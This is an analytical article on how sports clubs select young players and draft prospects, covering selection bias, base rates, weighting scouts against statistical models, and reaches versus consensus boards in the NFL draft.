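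This makes some well-known findings hard to interpret. Scientific American's *What Predicts NBA Success?* describes a study in which arm span and agility predicted how early clubs drafted a player. After allowing for college performance, these traits did not predict which players were productive in the NBA. Clubs may have overvalued long arms. But the same result could arise if long arms do help and clubs drafted short-armed players only when they had strengths that college statistics missed.

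Selection alone could also explain why Güllich and colleagues found that the very best adults had been slower starters than the nearly best. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes Michel Nivard's reply that early and adult performance go together in the whole population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the relationship. Someone who was ordinary at 12 needed other strengths to reach the top. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* reports such weakened and reversed relationships in simulations and in records from chess and athletics. Güllich and colleagues also found that the best children and the best adults are mostly different people. That finding does not depend on the comparison within the elite, and one reason for it is that the best adults are so rare.

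### Base rates

The base rate is the share of candidates who would succeed if a club took them all. In youth football it is very low. According to research cited by SRHE (2025), a learned society for higher education, England's professional academies have more than 10,000 boys at any one time, and fewer than 1 per cent will become professionals, even though all of them have already passed at least one selection.

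When success is this rare, even a good test is usually wrong about the players who pass it. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 will succeed, and that 80 per cent of the future successes pass the test, along with 10 per cent of everyone else. Of 10,000 candidates, 100 will succeed, and 80 of them pass. So do 990 of the other 9,900. Only 80 of the 1,070 who pass will succeed, or about 7.5 per cent:

(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.075

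A better test would mainly need to pass fewer players who will not succeed. If it passed every future success, the share of passed players who succeed would rise only to 9.2 per cent. If it instead wrongly passed 5 per cent of the rest rather than 10, that share would rise to 13.9 per cent. Waiting until players are older helps more. In an older group where one in five will succeed, about two-thirds of the players the original test passed would succeed.

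The 2019 critique gives a larger example. Of 100,000 under-12 players, 1,000 have the ability to reach the elite as adults, and a talent programme has 5,000 places. The selectors' ratings have a predictive validity of 0.40, which is high for a forecast so many years ahead. Of the 5,000 children they choose, 265 will reach the elite, or 5.3 per cent. That is about five times as many as random selection would find, but the selectors still miss 735 of the 1,000. Even perfect selection would have a success rate of only 20 per cent, because there are five places for every child with the ability.

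So even when selectors choose quite well, most of the children they select can fail, and most elite adults can come from outside the programme. A club will think its scouts are useless if it counts only its failures, or excellent if it remembers only its stars, and it has no list of the 735.

### Earlier selection as the outcome measure

Because adult success is rare and takes years to show, many researchers use selection as the outcome measure. The 2019 critique lists 40 football studies, most of which compare groups such as selected and rejected players, or elite and sub-elite. Only seven measured individual performance, and one of those used minutes played for the first team, which coaches also decide. Seventeen of the 40 tested players and recorded their level at the same time, so they could not show whether the tests predict later success.

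Comparing selected with rejected players is reasonable if the aim is to learn what coaches look for, but it misleads a club that uses the results to choose players. Suppose an academy's coaches tend to favor early-maturing boys. A researcher who compares the boys they selected with those they rejected will find that height and speed "predict success", and a club that gives those traits weight in a model will automate the coaches' preference. Judging scouts against past selections also penalizes a scout who spots a good player the coaches missed and rewards one who shares their prejudices.

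Instead of using selection as the outcome, the critique suggests counting what players do in matches and weighting the counts by position, using tracking data, or asking experts to rate performances on a structured form, though such ratings bring back the problem of disagreement between raters. *The validity of small-sided games in predicting 11-vs-11 soccer game performance* used performance in full matches as its outcome. Fitness and movement tests predicted it only weakly, which the researchers attribute partly to range restriction. They add that range restriction would also weaken the results for small-sided games, which are matches with fewer players on a smaller pitch.

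### Filling in the missing records

A club can start by following the players it releases. Jason Moran and colleagues traced nearly 200 Spanish academy players for ten years after their last academy test, taken between the ages of 13 and 18. Those who succeeded had stood out in self-confidence, receiving the ball, dribbling and coaches' ratings of technique, according to the University of Essex's *Just 4% of teen academy prospects play elite football* (2024). But only 12 became professionals, seven of whom reached Spain's top league, according to *Only 4% of teen football academy prospects make top tier, study finds* (2024). Twelve players are too few to show reliably which qualities matter.

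Few clubs seem to track how the players they release get on. Crystal Palace, a London club, said in 2022 that it would give released players three years of aftercare. The Conversation's *Being released from a football academy takes a serious toll* describes this as support for the players, but the club could also use the contact to learn how they got on. Even complete records would show only how released boys did without the academy's coaching.

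Other clubs' records can supply some of the missing information. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops methods for learning from the decisions of several people who apply different rules to similar cases. If one academy rejects small boys and another nearby accepts them, the first can use the second's records to see what it may be missing. This works only if the two academies see similar boys and coach them about equally well, and no such records exist if every club rejects small boys.

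The most direct remedy is to admit some candidates whom the club would normally reject. No sports club appears to have published such an experiment, but in 1943 the US Army Air Forces admitted more than a thousand applicants to pilot training regardless of their aptitude test scores. The men still had to pass a medical, and the flying schools did not know which cadets were in the experiment. Some officers had objected that the study was unwise because it might expose defects in a procedure that seemed to be working.

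Carretta and Ree report results for 1,036 of the men. Among all of them, every test predicted who would complete the training. Among those who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war, some tests did not significantly predict completion, and one seemed to predict failure. If the Army had only had records of selected men, it might have dropped a useful test or even marked candidates down for doing well on it.

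An academy with 20 places could admit its top 16 boys outright and draw lots among the next 12 for the other four. It would lose little, because scouts disagree so much about potential that the order from 17th to 28th is largely guesswork. Comparing the four with the eight who missed out would show how much the academy's coaching helps. But if 4 per cent of such boys become professionals, one academy would need 25 years to produce about four professionals this way, so clubs would have to pool their results. They could also use an earlier outcome, such as ratings by outside coaches who don't know how each boy got in. The academy's decision to keep a boy at 16 would not be a suitable outcome, because its own staff make that decision.

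Clubs could also randomise the method of selection, an idea D'Amour explains using work by Ben-Michael and colleagues on bail. A club would split 1,000 boys at random into two groups of 500. Scouts alone would choose 50 from one group, and scouts who could see a model's ranking would choose 50 from the other. Suppose three of the boys chosen by scouts alone became professionals, and six of those chosen with the model did. Both groups should have contained about the same number of boys who could have made it, so the scouts with the model missed about three fewer, even though nobody knows how many there were to find. A difference that small could easily be luck, so a real trial would need far more boys. The club would also have to keep the coaches from knowing which group each boy came from, in case they gave one group more of their time.

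## Do scouts and models predict better together?

A club can combine scouts and a model in four ways. It can show scouts the model's ranking before they choose, use scouts' ratings as an input to the model, start with an estimate based on scouting rank and correct it with statistics, or average the scouts' list with the model's. These methods differ mainly in how they set the weight of a scout's opinion.

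When scouts' ratings are an input to a model, analysts set their weight by fitting the model to players whose careers are already known, so grades that have predicted careers well count for more. Maymin (2021), in *Using Scouting Reports Text To Predict NCAA → NBA Performance*, built a basketball model of this kind. Its inputs include the text of scouting reports, physical measurements, college statistics and players' places in mock drafts, which are published forecasts of the draft order. The method needs years of old reports in a form a computer can read.

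A starting estimate, or prior, is useful for a player who has done little yet. Before the season, a prospect whom scouts rank tenth is given the typical value of past players ranked tenth. With each game, the estimate depends a little less on the scouts' ranking and more on the player's statistics.

Averaging two lists needs no past results. Fisher and Montague (2023), in *Improving the Aggregation and Evaluation of NBA Mock Drafts*, merged several authors' mock drafts in two ways, one based on points for each place on a list and the other on ranked-choice voting. Over time, each merged list was more accurate than any single author's. But the mock drafts forecast which players clubs would take, not which would turn out well.

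A person who decides after seeing the model's result can consider any other information, including a phone call that morning, and may trust the model for one player but ignore it for the next. This is called holistic combination. In an analysis by Kuncel and colleagues, it predicted job performance less accurately than a formula did.

### What a second opinion adds

Suppose a model's estimate of a player's career is 4 wins, with a typical error of 2, and a scout's estimate is 8 wins, with a typical error of 4. Here the typical error is the standard deviation of past misses. If the two make their errors independently, the best estimate weights each by its precision, which is 1 divided by the square of its error:

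model's precision = 1 ÷ 2² = 0.25

scout's precision = 1 ÷ 4² = 0.0625

combined estimate = (0.25 × 4 + 0.0625 × 8) ÷ (0.25 + 0.0625) = 4.8 wins

The model gets 80 per cent of the weight and the scout 20 per cent. The combined estimate has a typical error of 1.79, about a tenth smaller than the model's own. A plain average of the two would be 6 wins, with a typical error of 2.24, so the club would do better to ignore the scout than to weight him equally. If the two errors are independent, equal weights beat the model alone only when the scout's error is less than about 1.7 times the model's.

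The errors are unlikely to be independent. A scout who has read the player's statistics will be fooled by the same lucky month as the model, and both may overrate a boy born in January. If *m* is the model's error, *s* the scout's and *r* the correlation between them, the best weight for the scout is

(*m*² − *r* × *m* × *s*) ÷ (*m*² + *s*² − 2 × *r* × *m* × *s*)

The last column of the table shows the error if the club wrongly assumes independence and keeps the 80:20 weights.

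| Correlation between errors | Best weight for the scout | Best estimate (wins) | Its error | Error with 80:20 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 4.8 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 4.5 | 1.94 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| 0.8 | −0.33 | 2.7 | 1.79 | 2.29 |

When the correlation between the scout's errors and the model's is 0.5, the scout adds nothing to the model, even though his estimate is informative on its own. Above 0.5, the best weight on his estimate is negative. If the two share most of their errors and the scout's are larger, a scout's estimate far above the model's suggests that both are too high. Few clubs could measure the correlation well enough to act on this. A moderately accurate scout with his own view of the player can be more useful than a better one who mostly repeats the statistics.

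The same arithmetic applies when scouting provides the starting estimate. If the scouting estimate has an error of 4 and the error of a player's statistics is 20 divided by the square root of the games he has played, the statistics should get 14 per cent of the weight after 4 games, half after 25 games, and 80 per cent after 100 games.

### Coaches' ratings and tests in youth football

*Science or Coaches' Eye?* (Sieghartsleitner, Zuber and colleagues, 2019) compared coaches' ratings with measurements and then combined the two. Fifteen club coaches rated how well 117 Swiss under-14 boys were playing, from 0 to 100. The boys took seven tests of fitness and ball skills, and the researchers also collected data on motivation, family support, training history and maturation. Five years later, the researchers counted 20 of the boys as professionals because they were playing in Switzerland's top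 three leagues or had made the under-19 national team.

The researchers compared the formulas by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a formula scores a randomly chosen future professional above a randomly chosen other boy, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. It was 0.71 for the tests, 0.82 for the coaches' ratings, 0.85 for all the measurements without the coaches' ratings, and 0.93 for everything together. The table shows whom each formula would have selected.

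| Information used | Boys named | Became professionals | Professionals missed | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches' ratings | 52 | 19 | 1 | 71% |
| Tests | 40 | 14 | 6 | 73% |
| Coaches' ratings and tests | 47 | 19 | 1 | 75% |
| All measurements | 34 | 17 | 3 | 82% |
| All measurements and coaches' ratings | 30 | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Nobody named | 0 | 0 | 20 | 83% |

The full combination would have found nearly as many professionals as the coaches' ratings did while naming 22 fewer boys. But the researchers built each formula, and chose its cut-off, on the same 117 boys they used to score it. A formula with seven predictors and only 20 successes can fit chance patterns in its sample, and adding predictors makes the fit look better whether or not they improve predictions for new boys. The formula for the handball camp had the same flaw.

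The weights in the full formula are also a reason for caution. A coach's rating one standard deviation higher multiplied a boy's odds of becoming a professional by 12.5, but the plausible range ran from 3 to 53. In the same formula, better general fitness and speed sharply lowered the odds, multiplying them by 0.11. Sieghartsleitner and colleagues had not expected this and suggest that maturation and the similarity of the boys may partly explain it. The ratings did not test the coaches' eye alone, because the coaches knew the boys well, perhaps including their families and training histories. The outcome also depended on coaches' judgment, since other coaches decided who got into professional teams.

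The German study, *Nationwide Subjective and Objective Assessments of Potential Talent Predictors*, is far larger. It followed 13,869 boys from the national association's regional training centres. Three seasons later, 1,198 of them, or 9 per cent, were in a professional club's academy. With so many successes and only nine predictors, a fit produced by chance is not a serious concern. The table shows roughly how much of the difference between boys who reached an academy and boys who did not was explained by each set of predictors.

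| Age group when rated | Coaches' ratings | Tests | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-12 | 10% | 13% | 17% |
| Under-13 | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| Under-14 | 7% | 13% | 17% |
| Under-15 | 10% | 8% | 15% |

Combining the coaches' ratings with the test results improved predictions in every age group because, as in the wins example, each added information the other lacked. The coaches' four ratings correlated with one another at 0.51 to 0.79, but none correlated with any test at more than 0.22. The coaches added information especially through their ratings of tactical skill, which remained a useful predictor at every age after the formula had accounted for the tests. Among the tests, sprint speed contributed most to the predictions. In the three younger groups, a sprint one standard deviation faster multiplied a boy's odds of reaching an academy by 1.75 to 2.1.

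Negative weights appeared here too. Among the under-13s, a higher endurance rating lowered a boy's predicted chances in a formula that included his other ratings, although endurance on its own was positively correlated with success. The halo effect may be the reason, since the endurance rating would then reflect both the boy's running and the coach's general liking for him.

The coaches who gave the ratings generally had no part in the academies' later choices, so this is a cleaner test than the Swiss one. But the outcome was still selection by other coaches, who may share the raters' tastes. Even the best combination left at least four-fifths of the difference unexplained.

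### Scouting reports as data

The National Hockey League (NHL) runs its own scouting service, which ranks prospects before each draft. *Model Trees for Identifying Exceptional Players in the NHL Draft* (Schulte, Liu and Li, 2018) used that rank as one input to a model that sorts players by a series of yes-or-no questions and then fits a separate formula to each group. The most useful question was whether the scouts had ranked a player in roughly the top dozen. Of the players ranked that high, 82 per cent played at least one NHL game, compared with 16 per cent of lower-ranked players who had fewer than 12 points (goals plus assists) in the regular season.

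The model also picked out 13 players with strong playoff statistics whose average scouting rank was worse than the average for all players. Twelve of them reached the NHL. Schulte and colleagues found this group in the data they used to build the model, so the pattern still needs testing. On later drafts, the model's ranking correlated with games played at 0.71 to 0.85, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for the clubs' draft order. A simpler version that used only a split on scouting rank reached about 0.4. This is good evidence that statistics add to scouts' rankings. It is less clear how much the scouts added to the statistics, because Schulte and colleagues did not report a version without the scouting rank.

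Luo (2024), in *Improving NHL Draft Outcome Predictions using Scouting Reports*, tested how well scouting reports and statistics, separately and together, predict whether a player is on course for 200 NHL games within eight seasons. The data included 1,682 public reports on 1,074 prospects by journalists at The Athletic and ESPN. From each report, the language model GPT-3.5 scored the player's chance of reaching the NHL from 0 to 100 and tagged strengths and weaknesses such as skating or decision-making. Luo trained one model on these features and the writers' rankings, and another on statistics adjusted for league strength. A third model combined their predictions.

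Luo trained the models on drafts up to 2019 and compared them on the 2020 draft. The error in the table is the typical gap between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 for players on course and 0 for the rest.

| Information used | Error, forwards | Error, defencemen |
|---|---|---|
| Random guesses | 0.521 | 0.398 |
| Reports | 0.319 | 0.306 |
| Statistics | 0.311 | 0.246 |
| Both | 0.268 | 0.220 |

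Combining the scouting reports with the statistical model cut the model's error by 14 per cent for forwards and 11 per cent for defencemen. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. Giving every player the same average probability would typically produce an error about 30 per cent lower, or roughly 0.37 for forwards and 0.28 for defencemen. By that standard, the reports on defencemen were useless on their own, but they still improved the statistical model.

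The size of the gain is uncertain because Luo also used the 2020 draft to choose the models' settings, trying 100 versions of each type and keeping the best. In addition, GPT-3.5 learned from web text that included news about players from the earlier drafts, and Luo did not remove their names. Its high scores for players who later became stars may partly reflect memory of that news, in which case the formula would give its scores too much weight.

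Two of Luo's examples show what scouting reports and statistics each contributed. Moritz Seider, a defenceman, had scored few points for his age group, but the report writers explained that he was playing against grown men in Germany's top league at 17. He became one of the NHL's best young defencemen. The writers were less enthusiastic about Timo Meier, but his statistics were outstanding, and he went on to play more than 500 games.

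GPT-3.5 also scored reports consistently. When Luo ran the same reports through it ten times, 99.4 per cent of the scores matched the usual score for that report. Using the model removes the inconsistency of a human reader but not the disagreement between the scouts who wrote the reports. Alcox's thesis also combined hockey statistics with scouting reports, and its models outperformed the clubs' actual selections.

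Baseball has the largest public set of scouting reports. In *Trouble with the Curve*, Danovitch (2019) gathered almost 10,000 from MLB.com and FanGraphs and trained models to predict from the text alone whether a player would reach the major leagues. He masked names and numbers so that the models could not recognise a player or use his signing bonus. The models were right 81 to 82 per cent of the time, but 80 per cent of the players never reached the major leagues, so predicting failure for everyone would have done almost as well. Balanced accuracy, the average of the models' accuracy on players who reached the major leagues and on those who didn't, was 66 to 69 per cent, while guessing would score 50.

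The words in scouting reports carry some information. Danovitch did not test them alongside statistics, although he thought the combination would predict much better. Anyone who tries it would need to interpret the words carefully. He found that reports mentioning elbow surgery belonged more often to successful players, probably because writers stop covering players who don't recover.

### Scouting ranks as a starting estimate

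PRISM, the basketball model from Silver Bulletin, has no data on jumping and agility tests, medical examinations or interviews, and it uses a consensus of scouting rankings partly to make up for this. The consensus dominates in early November, when a college player may have played three games and his statistics are mostly noise, but the statistics dominate by early February.

PRISM's designers fitted a curve to past drafts to turn each rank into an expected value, because the expected gap between the first and fifth prospects is much larger than the gap between the 30th and 35th. They also adjust for the quality of each year's class, because the tenth-best prospect in a strong year may be better than the tenth-best in a weak one.

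According to Silver Bulletin, the consensus is better than PRISM at finding players who last in the NBA. But among those who do last, the consensus is "barely better than a coin flip" at telling which will be better, and PRISM has a significant edge. Football has a similar pattern. In *NFL Career Success as Predicted by NFL Scouting Combine*, Szekely, Sinnott and colleagues (2023) used the league's pre-draft test results to predict with 83 per cent accuracy whether a prospect would play at all, but could not predict how much a drafted player would play.

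PRISM's finding may come partly from which players clubs keep, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears for having scouts decide who belongs in the draft and the model order them. Suppose highly ranked players are worth 1 win a season on average and low-ranked players 0, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. Clubs are more patient with highly ranked players, keeping anyone worth at least 1 win, but they keep a low-ranked player only if he is worth at least 1.5. Half of the highly ranked players last, and they average 1.8 wins. Only 7 per cent of the low-ranked players last, and they average 1.9. Among the players who last, the consensus ranking therefore appears to favour the slightly worse group, even though the highly ranked players were a full win better on average before clubs chose whom to keep.

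PRISM's designers have not published a figure for its edge. A reader asked them for a version without the scouting ranks, which would show how much the ranks add. *This Draft Model Beats Front Offices* (Sutton, 2026) gives figures for another basketball model that starts from mock drafts. Sutton included mock drafts because he thinks NBA general managers usually do better than public models that use only statistics. Historically, 39.3 per cent of players drafted 16th to 30th became one of the 15 best in their class, compared with 46.4 per cent of the players in that range whom his model ranked in its top 15. He does not say how many players the model moved up, so the difference could be luck. He also says he would not make some of the model's picks himself.

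### Prospect lists and the Cardinals' formula

Nate Silver built PECOTA, a system that projected baseball players' performance from their statistics. In 2007 he compared its first list of prospects with the lists of scouts and journalists. The scouting lists had done slightly better for 2006, especially with pitchers, and he expected them to do so again. He argued in Baseball Prospectus that scouts could use a player's statistics, but PECOTA could not use most of what scouts saw. It rated Kevin Slowey just above Homer Bailey, who threw harder, and Silver thought PECOTA would have reversed the order if he could have given it their fastball speeds.

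PECOTA did about as well as the scouting lists on the very best pitching prospects. Baseball Prospectus found that its misses tended to be large and that it hardly distinguished among pitchers below the top names, where the scouting lists did better. When Baseball Prospectus published the full list, it also noted that PECOTA could not rank players with little or no professional record.

Silver returned to the 2006 lists in his book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). By the end of 2011, the players in PECOTA's top 100 had produced 546 wins, and those on the magazine Baseball America's list had produced 630, about 15 per cent more. The comparison favours people using statistics over statistics alone, but it covers only one year's lists. Win totals also depend partly on playing time, which clubs may have given more readily to players the magazine's sources liked.

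Silver also planned to merge PECOTA's list with one by Kevin Goldstein, a colleague who specialized in scouting. He was pleased that Goldstein paid less attention to PECOTA than the site's earlier lists had, because readers would then get two fairly separate opinions. Combining separate opinions helps because they are less likely to share the same errors. PECOTA would contribute the adjustments for age and league that people make badly in their heads.

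The St Louis Cardinals were by then doing something similar inside a club. Sig Mejdal, a former NASA engineer, joined them in 2005 and later followed his boss, Jeff Luhnow, to the Houston Astros. Ben Reiter's book *Astroball* (2018) describes their system, called STOUT because it was half "stats" and half "scouts". Mejdal turned scouts' judgements into numbers, checked them against the careers of past players, and combined them with college performance to produce a single ranking. A scout's view of a swing or a pitcher's delivery was weighted by how accurate such views had been in the past. This input method let scouts influence every decision without giving any one of them the final say.

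The Cardinals' drafts under Luhnow produced many major-league players, and the Astros won the World Series in 2017, but these results don't show how much the formula helped. The Astros had the first pick in three consecutive drafts, both clubs also worked on player development, and baseball's own investigation found that the 2017 team had used a camera to steal opponents' signs. A better test would compare the formula's accuracy on the same players with and without the scouts' grades, but neither club has published that comparison. The closest evidence is that Mejdal, who had seen the data, told The Ringer that scouts' reports added a great deal to the statistics.

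### What happens when scouts write fewer reports?

Billy Beane told Silver that Oakland's scouting budget was higher than ever because of the club's interest in statistics, according to a passage from Silver's book quoted in the forum thread *Philosophy of hockey sabermetrics*. But when Baseball America anonymously surveyed 27 scouts in the winter of 2024–25, 18 had little or no confidence in the future of scouting. At least three large-market clubs had cut cross-checkers, and others were leaving posts empty.

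Twenty-two of the 27 scouts thought their club placed at least reasonable value on their reports. But several described their job as supplying data, and one said of his club, "They want the grades for the model, not the words." Though scouts have an obvious interest in the question, they did not judge clubs' ability solely by how friendly the clubs were to scouts. None of the 26 who answered named the Baltimore Orioles, where Mejdal had gone after Houston, among the friendliest clubs to scouts, and 12 named it among the least friendly. Yet seven of 24 put the Orioles among the best at identifying talent, which made the club joint fifth.

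Clubs have a reasonable argument for some scouting cuts. In 2006 scouts knew how hard a pitcher threw, but PECOTA lacked that information. Clubs' own data now include it, so scouts no longer have this advantage over models. Scouts can still add information about health, physical development and psychology, where Ball sees little progress. One scout told Baseball America that getting to know a player's character was the hard part and that no formula could do it.

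Language models make scouts' written reports easier to use, since a club no longer needs someone to turn each report into numbers. *A Survey of Large Models in Sports* (2026) describes research systems that search football scouting data for relevant passages and give them to a language model. In 2024, the Spanish football club Sevilla and IBM announced a tool that searches the club's archive of more than 200,000 scouting reports. Faster searches are useful, but they can't provide information about a young player no scout has watched.

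With fewer reports, ratings would first become less reliable. For the Dutch scouts' ratings of potential, reliability would fall from 0.64 with three scouts to 0.37 with one. The weight a rating deserves in a simple formula is proportional to its reliability. A model that learned its weights when three scouts saw each player, and now receives one report, would therefore give that report about 70 per cent more weight than it should until analysts refitted it. Without second reports on the same players, the club also could not measure how far its scouts agree, or tell a generous scout from one whose region has strong players.

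Which players go unscouted matters as much as how many. A club that saves money by sending scouts only to prospects the model already rates highly will collect no reports on those the model underrates. After several drafts, its records would contain few cases in which a scout was right and the model wrong, and an analyst might conclude that scouts add nothing. Luo's combined model had a smaller version of this problem. When a player had no report, Luo used the prediction from the player's statistics instead, so the model had no independent assessment of the players the writers had skipped.

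The remaining reports could also become less independent of the model. Scouts who study its output before a game are likely to see what it led them to expect, so their errors will correlate more with the model's. If a language model drafts the report from statistics and video, the text will mostly repeat information the club already has. Luo found that players with longer reports tended to have better careers, presumably because scouts had more to say about players they believed in. A drafting tool that writes 300 words about every player would erase that signal.

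Scouts have incentives to bias their reports. Ball's *The Problem with Signing Scouts* describes how the industry credits each drafted player to the local scout who covered him, which tempts scouts to talk up the players they want and play down the rest. If one scout does this, his colleagues come under pressure to do the same. Cross-checkers can advocate for players too, but a second report at least gives the club something to compare with the first.

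A club could find out, at modest cost, what it loses by cutting scouts. It could keep sending two scouts to a random sample of players, including some the model ranks low, and have them file their grades before seeing the model's numbers. Every few years its analysts could fit the formula with and without those grades and compare the two versions on a draft not used to fit either. If the grades stopped improving the predictions, the club would have a sound reason to cut scouts further.

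## What happens when clubs depart from a pooled ranking?

Clubs keep their own rankings private, so outsiders study overrides using consensus boards, and American football has several. Anyone can compare each pick in the National Football League (NFL) draft with the player's place on a board and, a few years later, with his career. The league's 32 clubs choose players over seven rounds and often trade picks.

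### What goes into a consensus board

The football journalist Arif Hasan began compiling the best-known board in 2014. He merges analysts' "big boards", which rank players by how good the analysts expect them to be, into one list. He had about 60 big boards for the 2021 draft and more than 100 by 2024, according to the fantasy football columnist Adam Harstad (2024) in *Dynasty, in Theory*. Another board, from the site NFL Mock Draft Database, also includes more than 1,600 mock drafts, according to SIS Spotlight's *NFL Draft*.

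A consensus board is a mechanical average of analysts' opinions, not a statistical model fitted to the careers of past players. Sprint times and college records affect it only as far as each analyst took them into account. A comparison of clubs with the board is therefore between two groups of human judges, and cannot show how the clubs would do against a statistical model.

Compilers also choose whose lists to include and how to weight them, which can change a player's rank considerably. In 2023 the receiver Quentin Johnston was 13th on The Athletic's consensus board, 20th on Hasan's and 26th on NFL Mock Draft Database's. The Los Angeles Chargers took him 21st, which was late by The Athletic's list, about right by Hasan's and early by the database's.

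Hasan sorts his contributors into forecasters and evaluators. Vikings Territory's *2015 NFL Draft* explains that forecasters tend to predict what clubs will do because they hear some of what clubs know, including injuries and off-field trouble, along with the lies that clubs tell the media. Evaluators rely more on game film and public statistics. Zone Coverage compared both groups' rankings with how the players drafted in 2014 performed in their first professional season, on a scale that gave the best rookie 3,000 points. The forecasters' rankings missed by 213 points on average and the evaluators' by 259. Hearing from clubs may have helped a little, but one draft class's first season is limited evidence.

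### Clubs against the board

The analysis company Pro Football Focus (PFF) compared Hasan's board with the drafts of 2014 to 2019. About 80 per cent of the players whom clubs took in the first 100 picks were also in the board's top 100, and the share was similar at almost every other cut-off.

PFF then added up the career wins above replacement of the players on each list. The clubs' first 18 picks produced about 32 per cent more than the board's top 18. The gap closed soon afterwards, and the two lists stayed roughly level until the end of the third round, when the clubs' picks began to pull ahead again. This late lead is hard to interpret, because players whom every club passed over get fewer chances to play and earn wins.

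The clubs' early lead comes from a few players. If the lists overlapped by 80 per cent there too, they shared about 86 of their 108 players over the six drafts and differed on only 22 each. If the board's 22 were as good on average as the shared 86, the clubs' 22 would have to be worth, on average, more than two and a half times as much to produce that lead. A few quarterbacks could produce that gap, since a good one is worth far more wins than a good player at any other position, and PFF notes that the board's rankings do not account for this. Clubs also give early picks extra playing time, which would add to the clubs' total.

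So the clubs had some advantage over the public at the very top, where they spend the most effort, and little or none in the rest of the first three rounds.

### Reaches and fallers

A club reaches when it drafts a player well before his place on the board. A player drafted well after his place is a faller, or in fans' language a steal. Counting places exaggerates differences late in the draft, so PFF's *Investigating the steals and reaches in the 2021 NFL Draft* measured the gap in the value of the picks. Clelin Ferrell, 22nd on the board, went fourth in 2019, a famous reach. A club that takes the 150th player at 132 also moves him up 18 places, but the gap in value is much smaller and the pick draws little notice.

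Hasan calls a reach large if the pick number is at least 15 per cent lower than the player's rank, as when a club takes the 100th-ranked player 85th. He found that among the top 100 picks, large reaches fell short of their pick's usual value about 75 per cent of the time, and large fallers about 25 per cent. If half of all picks fall short, both rates are far from typical. Small reaches did slightly better than their pick's usual value on average.

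Harstad reports the result of a study based on Hasan's board. Establish The Run, a fantasy football site, ran a smaller test on running backs, receivers and tight ends drafted from 2016 to 2020, using a different board and its own standard for a "hit".

| Source | Large reaches | Large fallers |
|---|---|---|
| Hasan, top 100 picks | About 75% fell short of pick value | About 25% fell short |
| Harstad, on players from Hasan's board | Worth about as much as a pick halfway between draft position and board rank | No better than others taken at the same point |
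| Establish The Run | 4 hits in 33, against 27% expected | 7 hits in 12 |

All three results are unfavourable to reaches. If 27 per cent was the right expectation for Establish The Run's sample, chance alone would produce four hits or fewer about 3 or 4 times in 100. The results for fallers conflict, and the small test's 12 players are too few to resolve the conflict. Hasan counts players who beat their pick's value, so one who barely does so counts the same as a star. Harstad reports averages, so both could be right. The evidence that reaches disappoint is stronger than the evidence that fallers are bargains.

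A player ranked 80th whom a club takes 40th turns out to be worth about as much as a typical 60th pick. The analysts seem to have underrated him, but by less than the club thought. Part of the reason he did better than his ranking predicted may be the extra playing time that early picks get.

These tests compare a player picked earlier than the pooled ranking placed him with the usual value of the pick, which is less strict than comparing him with the highest-ranked player still available.

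### One keen club and many doubtful ones

A reach takes only one club, while a fall requires every club to pass. If 20 clubs choose before a player's expected turn, and each has a 5 per cent chance of rating him far above the board, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. For a player ranked 20th to be available at the 40th pick, clubs must pass on him 20 times. Even if each had only a one in five chance of taking him, that would happen about 1 per cent of the time.

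Harstad compares this with the stock market. Investors who think a share is overpriced can bet against it and push the price down, but a club that thinks a rival is about to draft a receiver too early has no way to delay his selection. The most optimistic club sets the player's draft position, whatever the other 31 think.

Auction theorists call the result the winner's curse. Many bidders estimate the value of something whose worth is uncertain but about the same to all of them. Their estimates may be right on average, but the bidder with the highest estimate wins, and that estimate is usually too high. Researchers first documented this among oil companies bidding for drilling rights.

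Take a player who will start 8 games a season. Each of the 32 clubs estimates this with an error that has a standard deviation of 3 games, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The expected highest estimate is

true value + 2.07 × standard deviation of the errors = 8 + 2.07 × 3 ≈ 14.2 games

The club with the highest estimate thinks it has found a regular starter, although its error is not unusual given how many clubs made estimates. The multiplier of 2.07 depends on the number of clubs, and it is smaller if their errors are correlated, because the highest estimate is then closer to the rest.

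| Clubs judging the player | Highest estimate too high by, independent errors | Same, if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 standard deviations | 0.40 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.46 |

A draft is not quite an auction, because the club that values a player most may choose late or need a different position. But a single club can make a similar error. If it rates 32 equally good players and takes the one it rates highest, it will overrate him by the same 2.07 standard deviations. Massey and Thaler (2005) note in *Overconfidence vs. Market Efficiency in the National Football League* that the more players a club examines, the better its pick will be, but the more likely he is to disappoint.

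A club can correct for this by averaging its own estimate with the board's, weighted by precision, as with a scout and a model. If the club estimates 14 games, the board's rank implies 8, and both have a typical error of 3, the best estimate is 11. If the board's error is 2 instead, the best estimate drops to 9.8. Harstad's halfway result is roughly what we would expect if the club's estimate and the board's deserved equal weight.

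### Taking him now or waiting

A reach also contains a guess about other clubs. If the favourite would still be there at the next turn, the club can have him and a better player now. Say the favourite is worth 5, the best other player on the list 4.5, and whoever is left at the next turn 2.5. With *p* for the chance that the favourite lasts:

take him now: 5 + 2.5 = 7.5

wait: 4.5 + 5*p* + 2.5 × (1 − *p*) = 7 + 2.5*p*

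Waiting is better whenever *p* is above 20 per cent, even though the club really does have the favourite first on its list.

Massey and Thaler think clubs underestimate *p* because of false consensus, the tendency to assume that others share one's opinions. In the experiment they cite, students who expected a woman to join the US Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63 per cent of students shared that view, while students who doubted it estimated 35 per cent. A club that loves a player will likewise assume that rivals are about to take him.

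In 2026 the San Francisco 49ers took the receiver De'Zhaun Stribling 33rd, although he was 99th on the consensus board. Their coach, Kyle Shanahan, said he did not want to wait and watch another club take Stribling with the 38th pick, according to *NFL Draft consensus boards* (2026). He said that over 22 years he had often seen a player taken two picks before his turn. People remember such losses more easily than the times a player was still available.

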